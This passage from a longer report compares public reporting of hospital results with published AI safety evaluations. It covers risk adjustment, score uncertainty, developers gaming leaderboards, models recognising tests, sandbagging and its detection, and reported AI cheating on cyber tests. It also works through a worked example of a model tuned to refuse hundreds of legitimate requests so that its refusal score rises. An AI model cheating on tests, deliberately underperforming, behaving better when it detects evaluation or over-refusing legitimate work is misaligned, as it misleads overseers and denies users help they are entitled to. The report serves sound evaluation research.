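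| Low scorers in childbirth still worse than expected two years later | 1 of 8 | two-thirds | almost two-thirds |

Hospitals believed that heavy bleeding after delivery was a major cause of their low scores. Most of those with private reports did nothing about it, although they knew as much about their own results as the hospitals in the newspaper did. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* points out that the two groups should have done equally well if knowing about a problem were enough to make managers fix it.

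Low scorers often improve by chance, because bad luck helped to put them at the bottom. Chance can't easily explain the last row, since low scorers in the other two groups should have rebounded too. But eight hospitals is a very small sample, and the Alliance had already been pressing its local hospitals to improve, which may have made them unusually responsive. Some of the improvement might also have come from better coding rather than better care. When the researchers asked hospitals in the public report how their scores would rise, 15% expected them to rise only through changes in how they coded their records.

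In a second analysis, which gave more weight to larger hospitals and more precise scores, hospitals with public reports improved about as much as those with private reports, and both groups did better than hospitals with no report. But when Hibbard and colleagues left out one large hospital in the public group that had got worse, the public group again improved the most. They had no strong reason to exclude it other than its effect on the result, so the Wisconsin study provides much clearer evidence that public reporting increased hospitals' efforts to improve than that it produced better outcomes.

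The private reports also contained less information about how other hospitals had done. The study therefore didn't test the kind of private comparison that American nuclear companies use, in which chief executives see one another's grades.

### Reputation mattered more than lost patients

The hospitals in the public report didn't lose or gain patients because of it. Hibbard and colleagues examined 2,234 hospital stays by the Alliance's employees and their families, from the year before publication and the year after, and found no shift towards better-rated hospitals. In the first couple of months, only 4% of people who came across the report used it to choose or recommend a hospital.

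Hospital managers had expected this. In the first survey, managers of poorly rated hospitals thought the report would damage their hospital's public image, but few expected it to affect their market share. They had some reason to worry about their image. Among people who had seen or heard about the report, 63% could name a poorly rated hospital soon afterwards, up from 40% of those surveyed before it came out. Two years later the figure had fallen to 46%, though by then almost half of those who knew about the report had talked to somebody about it.

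A bad reputation can reduce donations to a hospital and make it harder to recruit doctors and nurses. Professional pride probably mattered too. The researchers also suspected that hospitals worked harder because they expected another public report within two years, although the Alliance never published one.

Wisconsin was an unusual market because more than 85% of doctors in the area belonged to groups tied to one hospital, so patients who wanted to change hospitals usually had to change doctors too. Patients elsewhere have sometimes responded more. In New York, a worse death rate lowered a heart surgeon's odds of being chosen by about 7% to 8%, according to a study listed in *Mechanisms and impact of public reporting on physicians and hospitals' performance*, a review of research from 2000 to 2020. The review also lists a Pennsylvania study in which report cards didn't change which surgeons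 patients went to.

Publication also made hospitals angry. On a scale of 1 to 5, staff at hospitals in the public report rated the validity of the Wisconsin data 2.1 on average, compared with 2.6 among staff who had received private reports. Within the public-report group, staff at the worst-performing hospitals were the most critical. Resentment can threaten a reporting scheme's survival, as it did in Cleveland. Hibbard and colleagues suggest showing hospitals a first round of results in private and being more open about the methods.

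### Why New York's heart-surgery deaths fell

In 1989, New York State began collecting data on deaths after coronary bypass surgery, in which surgeons route blood around a blocked artery. It began publishing each hospital's death rate in December 1990 and later added rates for individual surgeons. Between 1989 and 1992, the death rate, adjusted for how ill the patients were, fell by 41%. *The Decline in Coronary Artery Bypass Graft Surgery Mortality in New York*, by Hannan, Kumar and colleagues, covers all 57,187 patients who had the operation on its own in those years.

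Publication probably did not cause all of the 41% fall, because heart surgery was getting safer across the country. California Healthline's *CARDIAC CARE* reports on a study of patients in Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people. Their death rate after bypass surgery fell by 33% in New York and by 19% nationally, so more than half of New York's improvement on this measure would probably have happened without publication.

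The Medicare researchers found that the share of New Yorkers who had their bypass in another state fell from 12.5% to 11.3%. It should have risen if, as some critics suspected, New York's surgeons were sending their riskiest patients to other states, where a death wouldn't count against them.

Hannan's *Provider profiling and quality improvement efforts in coronary artery bypass graft surgery* also found lower death rates among Medicare patients in regions that published results or ran formal improvement programmes. New Jersey, the only one of these regions to start its programme between 1994 and 1999, was also the only one whose rate fell significantly in those years. Because the study counted publication and improvement programmes together, it can't show whether hospitals needed the publicity to improve.

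But surgeons could also have improved their scores by choosing different patients within New York. Working through the correction that the state used shows how.

### How risk adjustment works

Risk adjustment means correcting a provider's results for how difficult its cases were. Suppose two hospitals, Hillside and Lakeside, each operate on 1,000 people a year. Across their state, 1% of low-risk patients and 6% of high-risk patients die, and the overall death rate is 3%.

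| | Hillside | Lakeside |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk patients | 800 | 200 |
| High-risk patients | 200 | 800 |
| Expected deaths | 20 | 50 |
| Actual deaths | 25 | 40 |
| Raw death rate | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Risk-adjusted death rate | 3.75% | 2.4% |

Hillside has a much lower raw death rate than Lakeside, but adjusting for patients' risk reverses the ranking. An average hospital with Hillside's patients would have had 20 deaths, 8 among low-risk patients and 12 among high-risk ones. Hillside had 25, which is 1.25 times as many. Multiplying the state's 3% death rate by 1.25 gives Hillside an adjusted rate of 3.75%. Lakeside had 0.8 times its expected number of deaths, so its adjusted rate is 2.4%.

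The correction works only if the analysts have data on what makes a patient risky. Suppose 50 of Lakeside's high-risk patients are so frail that 20% of them will die in surgery. Their surgeons can see this, but the state's data don't record it, so the formula gives 3 expected deaths among them when there will really be 10. If Lakeside refuses to operate on these 50 people, its expected deaths fall to 47 and its actual deaths to 30. Its adjusted rate improves from 2.4% to 1.9%, although its surgery is no better. If 30% of the people it turned away die without the operation, 15 will die instead of 10.

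### What happened to the sickest patients

*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) found that something like this had happened in New York and in Pennsylvania, which also published heart surgeons' results. The paper describes a survey in which 63% of heart surgeons said they accepted only healthier candidates for bypass because of report cards. In the same survey, 59% of cardiologists, who refer patients to surgeons, said it had become harder to find a surgeon for severely ill people.

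Surgeons could have reasons to avoid sicker patients even if risk adjustment were right on average. A few unlucky deaths could put a surgeon at the bottom of a table and ruin a career, while a few lucky survivals would help much less. Weaker surgeons also have more to gain from treating healthier patients, because almost any competent surgeon gets good results with them.

The researchers studied older Americans who had heart attacks between 1987 and 1994, whether or not they had surgery, so hospitals' choices about whom to operate on did not affect who was in the study. The researchers compared New York and Pennsylvania with other states, and their main measure of how ill patients were was the cost of their hospital care in the previous year.

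Between 1990 and 1994, that cost fell by 7% among bypass patients in the two report-card states, New York and Pennsylvania, and hardly changed elsewhere. Among all heart attack patients, it rose by similar amounts in both places. Bypass patients in the two states were therefore healthier than before, even though heart attack patients were not.

Report cards also led to more bypass operations, but all the extra operations went to patients who hadn't been in hospital the year before. These healthier patients benefited slightly, while sicker patients did worse. Sicker patients' chance of returning to hospital with heart failure within a year rose by roughly 2 percentage points, and their chance of a further heart attack by about half a point. Their death rate also rose by 0.8 points in one version of the analysis, but didn't change significantly in the other.

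This also helps explain why earlier studies were so favourable. Most of them looked only at people who had bypass surgery. When Dranove and colleagues did the same, they also found a fall in the death rate, of about one percentage point, but they attribute it to healthier patients rather than better care.

Their study covers only the first few years, when the set of surgeons would hardly have changed, so it would miss any longer-term gains from better training or from weaker surgeons giving up the operation. One early benefit was that teaching hospitals, which the researchers assumed were better on average, began treating a larger share of the sickest heart attack patients.

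The design of the report cards may have been part of the problem. New York and Pennsylvania reported deaths per operation, so patients who did not have the operation were not counted. The state governments of California and Wisconsin reported deaths among everyone with a given illness. Dranove and colleagues found no robust evidence that these reports changed who got surgery, and heart failure among heart attack patients fell slightly in California and Wisconsin. However, these reports used less detailed data than those in New York and Pennsylvania and may have attracted less attention.

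Avoiding risky patients could also widen racial gaps in treatment, if surgeons assumed that black and Hispanic patients were more likely to die. Werner, Asch and Polsky (2005), in *Racial profiling*, compared heart attack patients in New York with those in other states before and after the first report card. White patients were already more likely to get a bypass than black and Hispanic patients, and the gap widened in New York immediately after publication but not in the comparison states. It grew by between 2.0 and 3.4 percentage points, according to the 2000–2020 review. Over time it returned to about its earlier size.

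The study doesn't show what surgeons were thinking. The gap didn't widen for two other heart procedures that the report card left out. *Quality Report Cards, Selection of Cardiac Surgeons, and Racial Disparities*, the Commonwealth Fund's summary of work by Dana Mukamel and colleagues, reports that the scores could help minority patients reach better surgeons. Both findings could be true if fewer minority patients had surgery at first but those who did had better surgeons.

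Showing results only to the doctors concerned might encourage them to improve without giving them a reason to avoid risky patients, according to *Publicly reporting quality information may inadvertently reduce, rather than improve, care quality*, a summary of Werner and Asch's research. But most of Wisconsin's low-scoring hospitals did little about haemorrhage when their results were private.

### Stars and waiting times in England

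England's government put much more pressure on hospitals. From 2001 to 2005 it published annual ratings, from zero to three stars, for all National Health Service (NHS) trusts, the public bodies that run hospitals and ambulance services. Bevan and Hood call this "naming and shaming" in *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* (2006). Limits on waiting times were among the key targets. The maximum wait for planned hospital treatment was to be 18 months by March 2001, falling in stages to six months by the end of 2005. Managers of failing hospitals could lose their jobs, while successful managers got more freedom to run their hospitals.

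Scotland had the same kind of health service but didn't publish waiting times for each hospital or punish managers in this way, so it gives some idea of what would have happened in England without the policy. In *Did ‘targets and terror’ Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2007) estimated that the English policy cut the proportion of people on the waiting list who had waited more than six months by about 20%, and the proportion who had waited more than a year by about 60%.

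*Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper et al., 2008) looked for harmful side effects of England's waiting-time targets. Waits fell by 13 days on average and by 55 days for patients near the back of the queue, but the shortest waits got about a day longer. English hospitals didn't appear to make room by sending planned patients home sooner or admitting fewer emergencies. Deaths within 30 days of admission fell relative to Scotland, including among heart attack patients. English hospitals also admitted more patients when they were closer to missing their targets, which suggests that the targets changed managers' behaviour.

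But managers could also meet a target by changing which patients counted. The limit applied only to people on the "active" waiting list. A hospital could suspend patients from the list if it decided they weren't medically ready for treatment or if they couldn't attend on the first date offered, and the suspended time was left out of their total wait. Propper and colleagues found signs that hospitals used suspensions and removals to improve their figures. They concluded that this hadn't harmed patients' health, at least on the measures they had.

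Bevan and Hood (2006) are more critical. In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, they compare England's system to Soviet planning, which succeeded at first and later collapsed. They argue that a government managing by targets assumes that the part it measures can represent the whole, and that neither measurement problems nor gaming matter much. They also question whether the government's audits were good enough to catch gaming. The Scottish comparison answers some of this criticism, since several unmeasured parts of care did not get worse, though nobody could check everything a hospital might neglect.

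The English evidence also cannot show what publication achieved on its own, because a manager who might be fired has a strong reason to cut waiting times whether or not the public sees the figures.

### What reviewers made of the evidence

In 2018 reviewers for Cochrane, a network that assesses medical research, looked for well-designed studies of published health-care results. Their review, *Can the public release of performance data in health care influence the behaviour...*, covers 12 studies, with more than 7,570 providers and 3.3 million patient visits, prescriptions and other encounters. They concluded that publication may make little or no difference to which services patients choose or how providers perform, though it may slightly improve some patient outcomes. They had low certainty in all of these findings and called the evidence "inadequate to directly inform policy and practice".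 The studies gave no evidence about adverse effects, so they don't show whether New York's report cards harmed sick patients.

The finding that providers' performance didn't improve comes from one study of 82 providers, while the finding that outcomes might have improved comes from five much larger studies. This may explain why the two findings seem at odds. The reviewers also found that the studies' results were inconsistent and that they covered very different schemes, from heart attacks in one country to hip replacements in another.

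Later research hasn't changed this conclusion much. The review of studies from 2000 to 2020 lists positive, negative and null results, sometimes for the same kind of report card. A study from January 2026, *Public Reporting of Quality and Clinical Outcomes in the Get With The Guidelines–Stroke Registry*, found that 95.2% of stroke patients got every recommended treatment at American hospitals that published their results, compared with 92.3% at hospitals that didn't. But the hospitals that published had chosen to do so, and good hospitals have more reason to publish.

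Researchers will probably keep struggling to isolate the effect of publication. *How Financial and Reputational Incentives Can Be Used to Improve Medical Care* explains that providers usually learn what an authority will measure before it publishes anything, so they can start improving early. Authorities also tend to introduce publication alongside other reforms. A regulator that wanted better evidence about AI could copy Wisconsin by publishing some test results and sharing others privately, then see which problems developers fixed first.

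### Turning away hard cases in AI

An AI regulator wouldn't need risk adjustment for most of its tests, because it can send every model the same requests, whereas New York couldn't give every surgeon the same patients. It would need risk adjustment if it published real incidents, because a model used mainly by security firms will get more dangerous requests than one that writes advertisements. A developer could then improve its score by dropping customers whose risk the adjustment underestimated.

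In safeguard tests, the closest equivalent to refusing a frail patient is refusing a legitimate user whose request looks dangerous. A hospital toxicologist may need to know how a nerve agent affects the body, and an engineer may want to attack a company's network to find its weak points. Suppose a model gets 1,000 harmful requests and 1,000 legitimate ones of this kind, and refuses 900 of the harmful ones and 50 of the legitimate ones. After a regulator starts publishing the share of harmful requests each model refuses, the developer makes the model more cautious, and it refuses 980 harmful requests and 400 legitimate ones. Its published score rises from 90% to 98%, but it also refuses 350 more legitimate requests. Some of the users it refuses may switch to a model with weaker safeguards, and others may leave flaws in their networks for criminals to find.

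California and Wisconsin's illness-based reports suggest solving this problem by counting everyone who needed help instead of only those who got a particular treatment. An AI regulator could publish how often each model refuses legitimate requests next to how often it refuses harmful ones. Developers might still learn to recognise the test's legitimate requests, so the regulator would have to keep changing them.

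The English waiting lists suggest another way to avoid hard cases. If a regulator tested only models on general sale, a developer could keep its riskiest model out of the tests by calling it a "preview" while selling it to thousands of customers. A rule based on how many people can use a model, or on what the model can do, would be harder to get around than one based on the developer's label.

Wisconsin's results give more support to publication. Like hospitals, AI developers depend on their reputations with customers, staff and legislators, and many of their customers can change suppliers more easily than a patient in Madison could change hospitals. But Wisconsin's hospitals already had ways to reduce bleeding after childbirth, and publicity mainly gave them a reason to act. Publishing AI results would probably work best where a remedy already exists, such as when one developer blocks a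 common jailbreak that its rivals haven't bothered to fix. If nobody knows how to stop models from deceiving their users, a bad score might embarrass a developer into doing more research, but the developer would have no fix to adopt.

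## Can AI safety scores be compared fairly?

Test results can mislead even if a regulator gives every AI model the same test. Some errors shift all the scores by about the same amount. For example, if a tester gave every model too little time, all the models might score ten points too low, but the ranking would still be right. Such an error matters more when the regulator sets a maximum allowed score, because a dangerous model could score just below it. Other errors help or hurt some models more than others, and these can rank the wrong developer first.

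### Is 87 better than 83?

ISED, Canada's industry department, gives the example of two models that score 83 and 87 on a 100-question test. The questions are a sample of those the tester could have asked, so each score is partly luck. ISED gives a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89% for the first model, and the same method gives 79% to 92% for the second.

Two intervals can overlap slightly even when the models really differ. A better check is the standard error of the difference, which measures how much the gap would typically vary if the tester used new questions. For a score *p* on *n* questions, the squared standard error is *p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*, which is 0.00141 for the first model and 0.00113 for the second. The standard error of the difference is the square root of their sum, 0.050, or 5 points. The 95% interval for the gap extends about two standard errors either side of 4 points,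 so the second model could be anything from 14 points better to 6 points worse. If the scores stayed at 83% and 87%, the tester would need about 600 questions to rule out a tie.

This calculation treats the two models' answers as unrelated. Because both models answer the same questions, comparing them question by question often gives a more precise result, but even that can't establish which model is better here. In the most favourable case, the second model correctly answers every question the first did, plus four more. If the two models were equally good, each of those four questions would be as likely to favour one as the other, and all four would favour the same model one time in eight.

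Asking the same 100 questions again would help only to a limited extent. CAISI distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Repetition can measure accuracy on the fixed set very precisely, but the public mostly needs to know the wider accuracy, because criminals can ask questions that aren't on the test.

In its report on GLM-5.2, CAISI gave a standard error for each score, so readers can do the same calculation for American rivals:

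| Comparison | Gap in points | Standard error of the gap | Could it easily be chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview over GPT-5.5, browser attacks | 16.5 | 1.6 | No |
| GPT-5.5 over Opus 4.8, browser attacks | 2.6 | 1.6 | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 over Opus 4.8, hacking puzzles | 22.1 | 4.0 | No |
| GPT-5.5 over Mythos Preview, hacking puzzles | 4.9 | 3.9 | Yes |

A question-by-question comparison might settle the two doubtful rows. Without one, a fair table would show them as ties. Models are even harder to rank on expensive tests with few attempts. In AISI's simulated 32-step network attack, Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. If two models each had a 50% chance of success on every attempt, their totals would still differ by three or more about a quarter of the time.

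### The same test with different settings

Adding more questions reduces the effect of chance, but it doesn't correct for the tester's settings. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 shows how many choices a tester has to make. CAISI has since changed its name, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

Developers usually protect AI products in two ways, by training the model to refuse some requests and by putting separate filters around it. CAISI switched off the American models' filters for its capability tests but left the trained refusals in place, so a model that refused some tasks could look less capable than it was. It switched the filters back on for its safeguard tests.

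CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and added no filters, as a company that downloaded the model might do. It warned that tests of Z.ai's own online service could give different results, especially for security and safeguards. The safeguard results therefore compare complete American products with a Chinese model on its own. That comparison is fair for a customer who plans to run GLM-5.2 privately but may be misleading for one who plans to use Z.ai's service.

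Instructions on how to format an answer can change a score. For its mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai that asked for an explanation, an exact answer and a level of confidence. Scores were 5–10% lower without it. On each of the three tests, all five models in CAISI's table were within 4 points of one another, so a prompt that helped only some of them could move a model from last place to first.

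The same limit can also affect models differently. CAISI stopped each attempt at ExploitBench, the browser-attack test, after 300 messages. A model that works in many small steps could run out of messages on a task it would otherwise have finished, while a rival that takes bigger steps might never reach the limit.

GLM-5.2 has two official scores on that test. It scored 21.4% in CAISI's own report. The Decoder reported that it scored 24.4% in the joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 later the same month. If the second score was about as precise as the first, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about one time in fifty, so the two set-ups probably differed. The gap is bigger than GPT-5.5's lead over Opus 4.8, so a regulator that copied one model's score from an older report could get the order wrong.

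Testers can't always run every test on every model. For example, CAISI and AISI ran only selected cyber tests on Kimi K3 because of how the model was hosted. Comparing models then requires a way to combine results from different sets of tests.

### Combining tests into one number

CAISI does this with item response theory, which exam boards use to compare students who answered different questions. The method uses successes and failures to estimate each model's ability and each task's difficulty. A model's chance of solving a task depends only on the difference between the two. On CAISI's scale, a model with 400 more points than another has ten times the odds (the ratio of successes to failures) of solving any given task.

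Suppose a weaker model solves half the tasks of a certain difficulty. Its odds are 1 to 1. A model 400 points higher has odds of 10 to 1, so it solves 10 out of every 11, or 91%. The same 400 points make less difference on easy tasks:

| Weaker model solves | Model 200 points higher solves | Model 400 points higher solves |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26% | 53% |
| 50% | 76% | 91% |
| 90% | 97% | 99% |

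In CAISI's report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-5.5 leads the DeepSeek model by 460 points, so it should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek solves half the time.

The method assumes that a model with more ability is more likely to solve tasks in every subject. DeepSeek's model doesn't fit this assumption neatly, because it scored 199 points below Anthropic's Opus 4.6 overall but slightly higher on all three mathematics tests. When models have different strengths, their order on the combined scale depends on which tests CAISI includes and how much weight it gives each one. CAISI gave equal weight to five subjects, only one of which was cyber. It also produces a separate scale for cyber skill, which is more useful for judging danger.

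Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, argued that three of the nine tests accounted for the huge gap in the DeepSeek comparison, and that each of the three had a problem. CAISI ran only part of the hacking-puzzle test on DeepSeek and estimated the rest. The second test, which involves rewriting programs in another language, is private. CAISI scored the third, an abstract reasoning test called ARC-AGI-2, differently from the public leaderboards.

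GPT-5.5 led DeepSeek by 33 to 39 points on these three tests and by at most 7 on the other six. It was never behind, so the criticism affects the size of its lead but not which model ranks higher. Opus 4.6 also beat DeepSeek on all three disputed tests, but DeepSeek scored higher on four of the other six. The ranking of Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek therefore depends heavily on the tests that Brand and Lambert question.

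Their other objection was that CAISI used the same simple software to run every model. Developers train their models to work with particular tools, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, and a model may do much better with those tools. Brand and Lambert wanted each model tested with the tools it was trained to use and with prompts written for it. They disagreed about the result, with Brand seeing a smaller gap between open and closed models than Lambert did.

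CAISI doesn't appear to have replied to its critics directly, but its report answers part of their criticism. It used the same software and limits to keep the comparison equal, and included private tests because developers couldn't have trained on them. It also noted that the tests DeepSeek chose to report put its model about two months behind the American leaders, while CAISI's own tests put it about eight months behind. Because of that gap, I think the private test measures something useful. Estimating a score from part of a test is harder to defend when the result matters so much.

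Other combined measures give different gaps. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the best open-weight models had been four months behind closed ones on average since January 2026. It also estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by four to 14 months since 2023, with an average of seven. These figures compare different groups of models over different periods, so they don't show whether CAISI was right about DeepSeek.

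Brand and Lambert's approach has a clear advantage for measuring danger, since a criminal will use whatever tools work best. But it gives the tester more chances to help one model more than another. A regulator could publish two results, one with identical tools and one with the best tools each developer could suggest.

### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a car in a crash test, an AI model can sometimes detect that it is being tested. This is called evaluation awareness, and it matters most for behaviour evaluations, because a model that detects a test may behave better than it would with a real user.

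Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to judge which conversations were tests and which were real. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would have rated the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 92% for the human comparison group. That model is long out of date, and newer ones may well be better at telling the two apart.

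Models that recognise a test may not change their behaviour, but if they do, the ranking can be badly wrong. Suppose two models, Alder and Birch, take unauthorised actions in 20% and 10% of real tasks respectively. Both behave perfectly when they recognise a test and as usual when they don't. Alder recognises 80% of tests, so it misbehaves in 4% of them. Birch recognises 20%, so it misbehaves in 8%. The published table would show Alder misbehaving half as often as Birch, although it misbehaves twice as often in real tasks.

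A model might also hide a dangerous skill by deliberately doing badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this in the pattern of a model's answers. A model that fails easy questions but passes much harder ones is suspicious, even if its total score looks ordinary. The researchers told models to underperform and set their detector to raise a false alarm about 10% of the time. It caught 90% of runs in which a model held back on certain categories of question, and 97% of those in which particular questions triggered the underperformance.

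The method worked less well on models that underperformed evenly, because they looked like ordinary weaker models. Rivera and colleagues still caught 84% of these runs by comparing the models with their own past results, but a regulator testing a new model before release would have no past results to use. The researchers also caution that models told to underperform are probably easier to catch than models trained to do it.

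### Models that cheat

In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that all five models it examined sometimes tried to cheat on cyber tests, though AISI hadn't asked them to. AISI defined cheating as any shortcut that broke a test's rules or went outside its scope, without assuming that the models meant to deceive anyone.

AISI ran 475 attempts for each model, according to Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* lists the rates:

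| Model | Developer | Attempts with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% |
| Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% |
| Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% |

If each attempt was independent, the gap between the top and bottom rows is about three standard errors, so it's unlikely to be due to chance. The gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 could easily be due to chance. AISI used another AI model to detect the cheating and warned that this detector may have missed some, so the true rates could be higher. The order could also be wrong if the detector was better at spotting some models' methods than others'.

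These numbers are a comparison of how rival developers' models behave, but cheating can also distort any capability score. Suppose Oak's model solves 60 of 100 tasks honestly, while Willow's solves 55 honestly and passes eight more by cheating. Unless the tester notices the cheating, Willow's model will lead by 63 to 60.

CAISI found a small real example when it checked results on Cybench, a set of 40 cyber tasks. It identified three unintended solutions by OpenAI's GPT-5 and one by OpenAI's o3, but none by the other models it checked, including those from Anthropic and DeepSeek. If CAISI had counted these as successes, only OpenAI's scores would have risen.

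Testers can't rely on asking models about cheating. In AISI's experiments, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't help either. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7 left no reasoning about the relevant action in 87% of cases. AISI therefore reviews test records by hand before it publishes capability results, and to the best of its knowledge, none of those results includes a successful cheat. But manual review takes time, and AISI expects cheating to become harder to detect as models improve. Cheating also significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

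Open-weight models have the same problem. Irregular found in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had reached correct answers by cheating, according to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026).

CAISI recommends reviewing test records, closing loopholes and telling models clearly what they may do, partly to make comparisons fairer. Testers also need a common rule for handling attempts in which they catch a model cheating. If they count the attempt as a failure, the model loses a point even if it could have solved the task without cheating. If they discard the attempt, a model that cheats mostly on hard tasks gets an easier test than its rivals.

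### Do safety tests measure safety?

A test can be precise and free of cheating but still measure the wrong thing. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) found that scores on many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with models' general capability. A developer could therefore build a more capable model, do no extra safety work and present the higher score as progress on safety. A league table based on such tests would mostly rank developers by their models' capability.

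More recent evidence suggests that safety tests measure several different things. Rivera and colleagues tested 192 models on more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks. Three broad traits explained 77% of the variation between models: how strictly they refuse, how truthful they are, and how they handle harm that depends on context. The researchers didn't compare these traits with general capability, so their results don't overturn Ren's. AISI's cheating data is a more direct counterexample because it shows no consistent relationship between capability and how often models cheated, but it covers only five models.

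Rivera and colleagues also found that two of the benchmarks, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, ranked models almost identically because both reward refusing harmful requests. A third, OR-Bench-Hard, rewards answering harmless requests that look dangerous, and models that did well on the first two tended to do badly on it. Averaging all three can therefore mislead people, because it counts refusal twice. Suppose Alder scores 96 and 94 on the two refusal tests and 50 on answering harmless requests, while Birch scores 78, 76 and 80. Alder has the better average, 80 to 78. If the regulator first combines the two refusal scores into one average, Birch leads by 78.5 to 72.5.

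Two tests of the same safeguard can give different results. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most of a set of 30 openly malicious cyber requests. But the model never refused when CAISI asked it to build working attacks in ten ExploitBench tasks, without the malicious wording. A table based on only one of these tests would make the model's cyber safeguards look either strong or absent, depending on which test it used.

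### How long a score lasts

CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July 2026, a month after Z.ai released the model. Four weeks later, Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, which has the same design but more training, according to SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai debuts GLM-5.3 with long-horizon coding, cybersecurity upgrades* (2026). On 30 October, Japan's AI Safety Institute reported that the new model was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). CAISI's results still applied to downloaded copies of GLM-5.2, which don't change, but anyone who used them in September to judge Z.ai's best model would have badly underestimated it.

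A closed model's safety score can become outdated without a new release. For example, OpenAI changed GPT-5.5's protections after AISI's testers broke them, so an earlier score would no longer have described the current product.

Regular short tests could catch many of these changes. Rivera and colleagues found that 75 well-chosen questions, fewer than 2% of their full set, gave nearly the same estimates of the three traits. By comparing a model's answers with its earlier ones, they detected 94–97% of runs in which a model had been swapped or was holding back evenly. A regulator could run such a check every week and mark a score as out of date when the answers changed. It would then need to retest the rivals too, because a model tested in June faces newer jailbreaks than one tested in March.

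## How developers and buyers have responded to published AI comparisons

AI developers have competed on a public leaderboard since 2023, and some have tested many versions of a model in private and published only the best. Safety comparisons are newer, and it's much less clear whether they have made models safer or changed what customers buy.

### How Chatbot Arena ranks models

Visitors to the leaderboard Chatbot Arena type a request, get answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena, which runs the site, turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that estimates each competitor's strength from its wins and losses. Beating a strong model raises a score more than beating a weak one, and Arena can rank two models that have never been compared directly.

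As on CAISI's scale for overall ability, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. A model that leads by 100 points should win 64% of the votes, and one that leads by 20 points should win 53%. A user would therefore barely notice a 20-point lead, but it can move a model several places up the table.

Arena ranks AI models by users' votes, which show which answers people like but are weak evidence about safety. Developers still want to rank highly, so Arena is a good place to look for attempts to game published comparisons.

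### Publishing the best of many attempts

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million votes on 243 models from 42 developers. It found that Arena let some developers enter several private versions of a model under other names, then publish only the one they preferred. Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and Google had 10. The study found none from academic labs. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, a developer that competes on the leaderboard and had asked Arena why users saw its model so rarely.

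Private testing can raise a score even if all the versions are identical. Suppose Willow's model has a true score of 1,200, but each test is equally likely to give 1,190 or 1,210 by chance. If Willow tests one copy, its score will average 1,200. If it tests two and keeps the better score, it gets 1,210 unless both score low, which happens one time in four, so its average rises to 1,205.

Real errors follow something closer to a bell curve. If the typical error is 11 points, about what Singh and colleagues' margins of error imply, the best score rises with the number of copies like this:

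| Identical copies tested | Average of the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 |
| 2 | 1,206 |
| 10 | 1,217 |
| 27 | 1,222 |

If Oak's model deserves 1,210 points and Oak tests it once, Willow will usually finish ahead by testing 27 copies of a worse model.

Singh and colleagues tried this on Arena by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. They then submitted two slightly different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. They also simulated bigger groups of variants, but the paper's figures for the gain are hard to reconcile. It gives about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another.

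Arena first replied that it publishes a score only for the model a developer releases. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, was disappointed that Arena had not addressed the main problem, which is that a developer can use the scores to choose which model to release. The Decoder reported that Arena also disputed that entering several variants automatically gives a developer an advantage.

In a longer response, Arena argued that the bias disappears quickly as users cast new votes on the released model. It promised to state openly that any developer may test several variants. If a developer had tested more than 10 at once, Arena would mark the released model's score as provisional until 2,000 new votes came in.

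New votes reduce the effect of luck. If luck makes Willow's score 22 points too high at first and the released model then gets as many new votes as it had before, the error falls to about 11 points, provided Arena counts all votes equally. But new votes don't help if Willow picked the version that best suits the tastes of Arena's users, because those users will keep voting for it.

Meta's Llama 4 entry had this second problem. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the version it entered was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena then added the downloadable version and said it would update its policies. A regulator could avoid some of this trouble by testing the product on sale. Singh and colleagues' main recommendation was to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants, so developers can't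 hide the bad ones.

### Learning the test

Developers can also raise a score by training on the test. The presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data is called contamination. If a model can solve 60% of 100 questions on its own but has memorised the answers to 20 of them, it will get those 20 right and about 48 of the other 80, for a score of 68.

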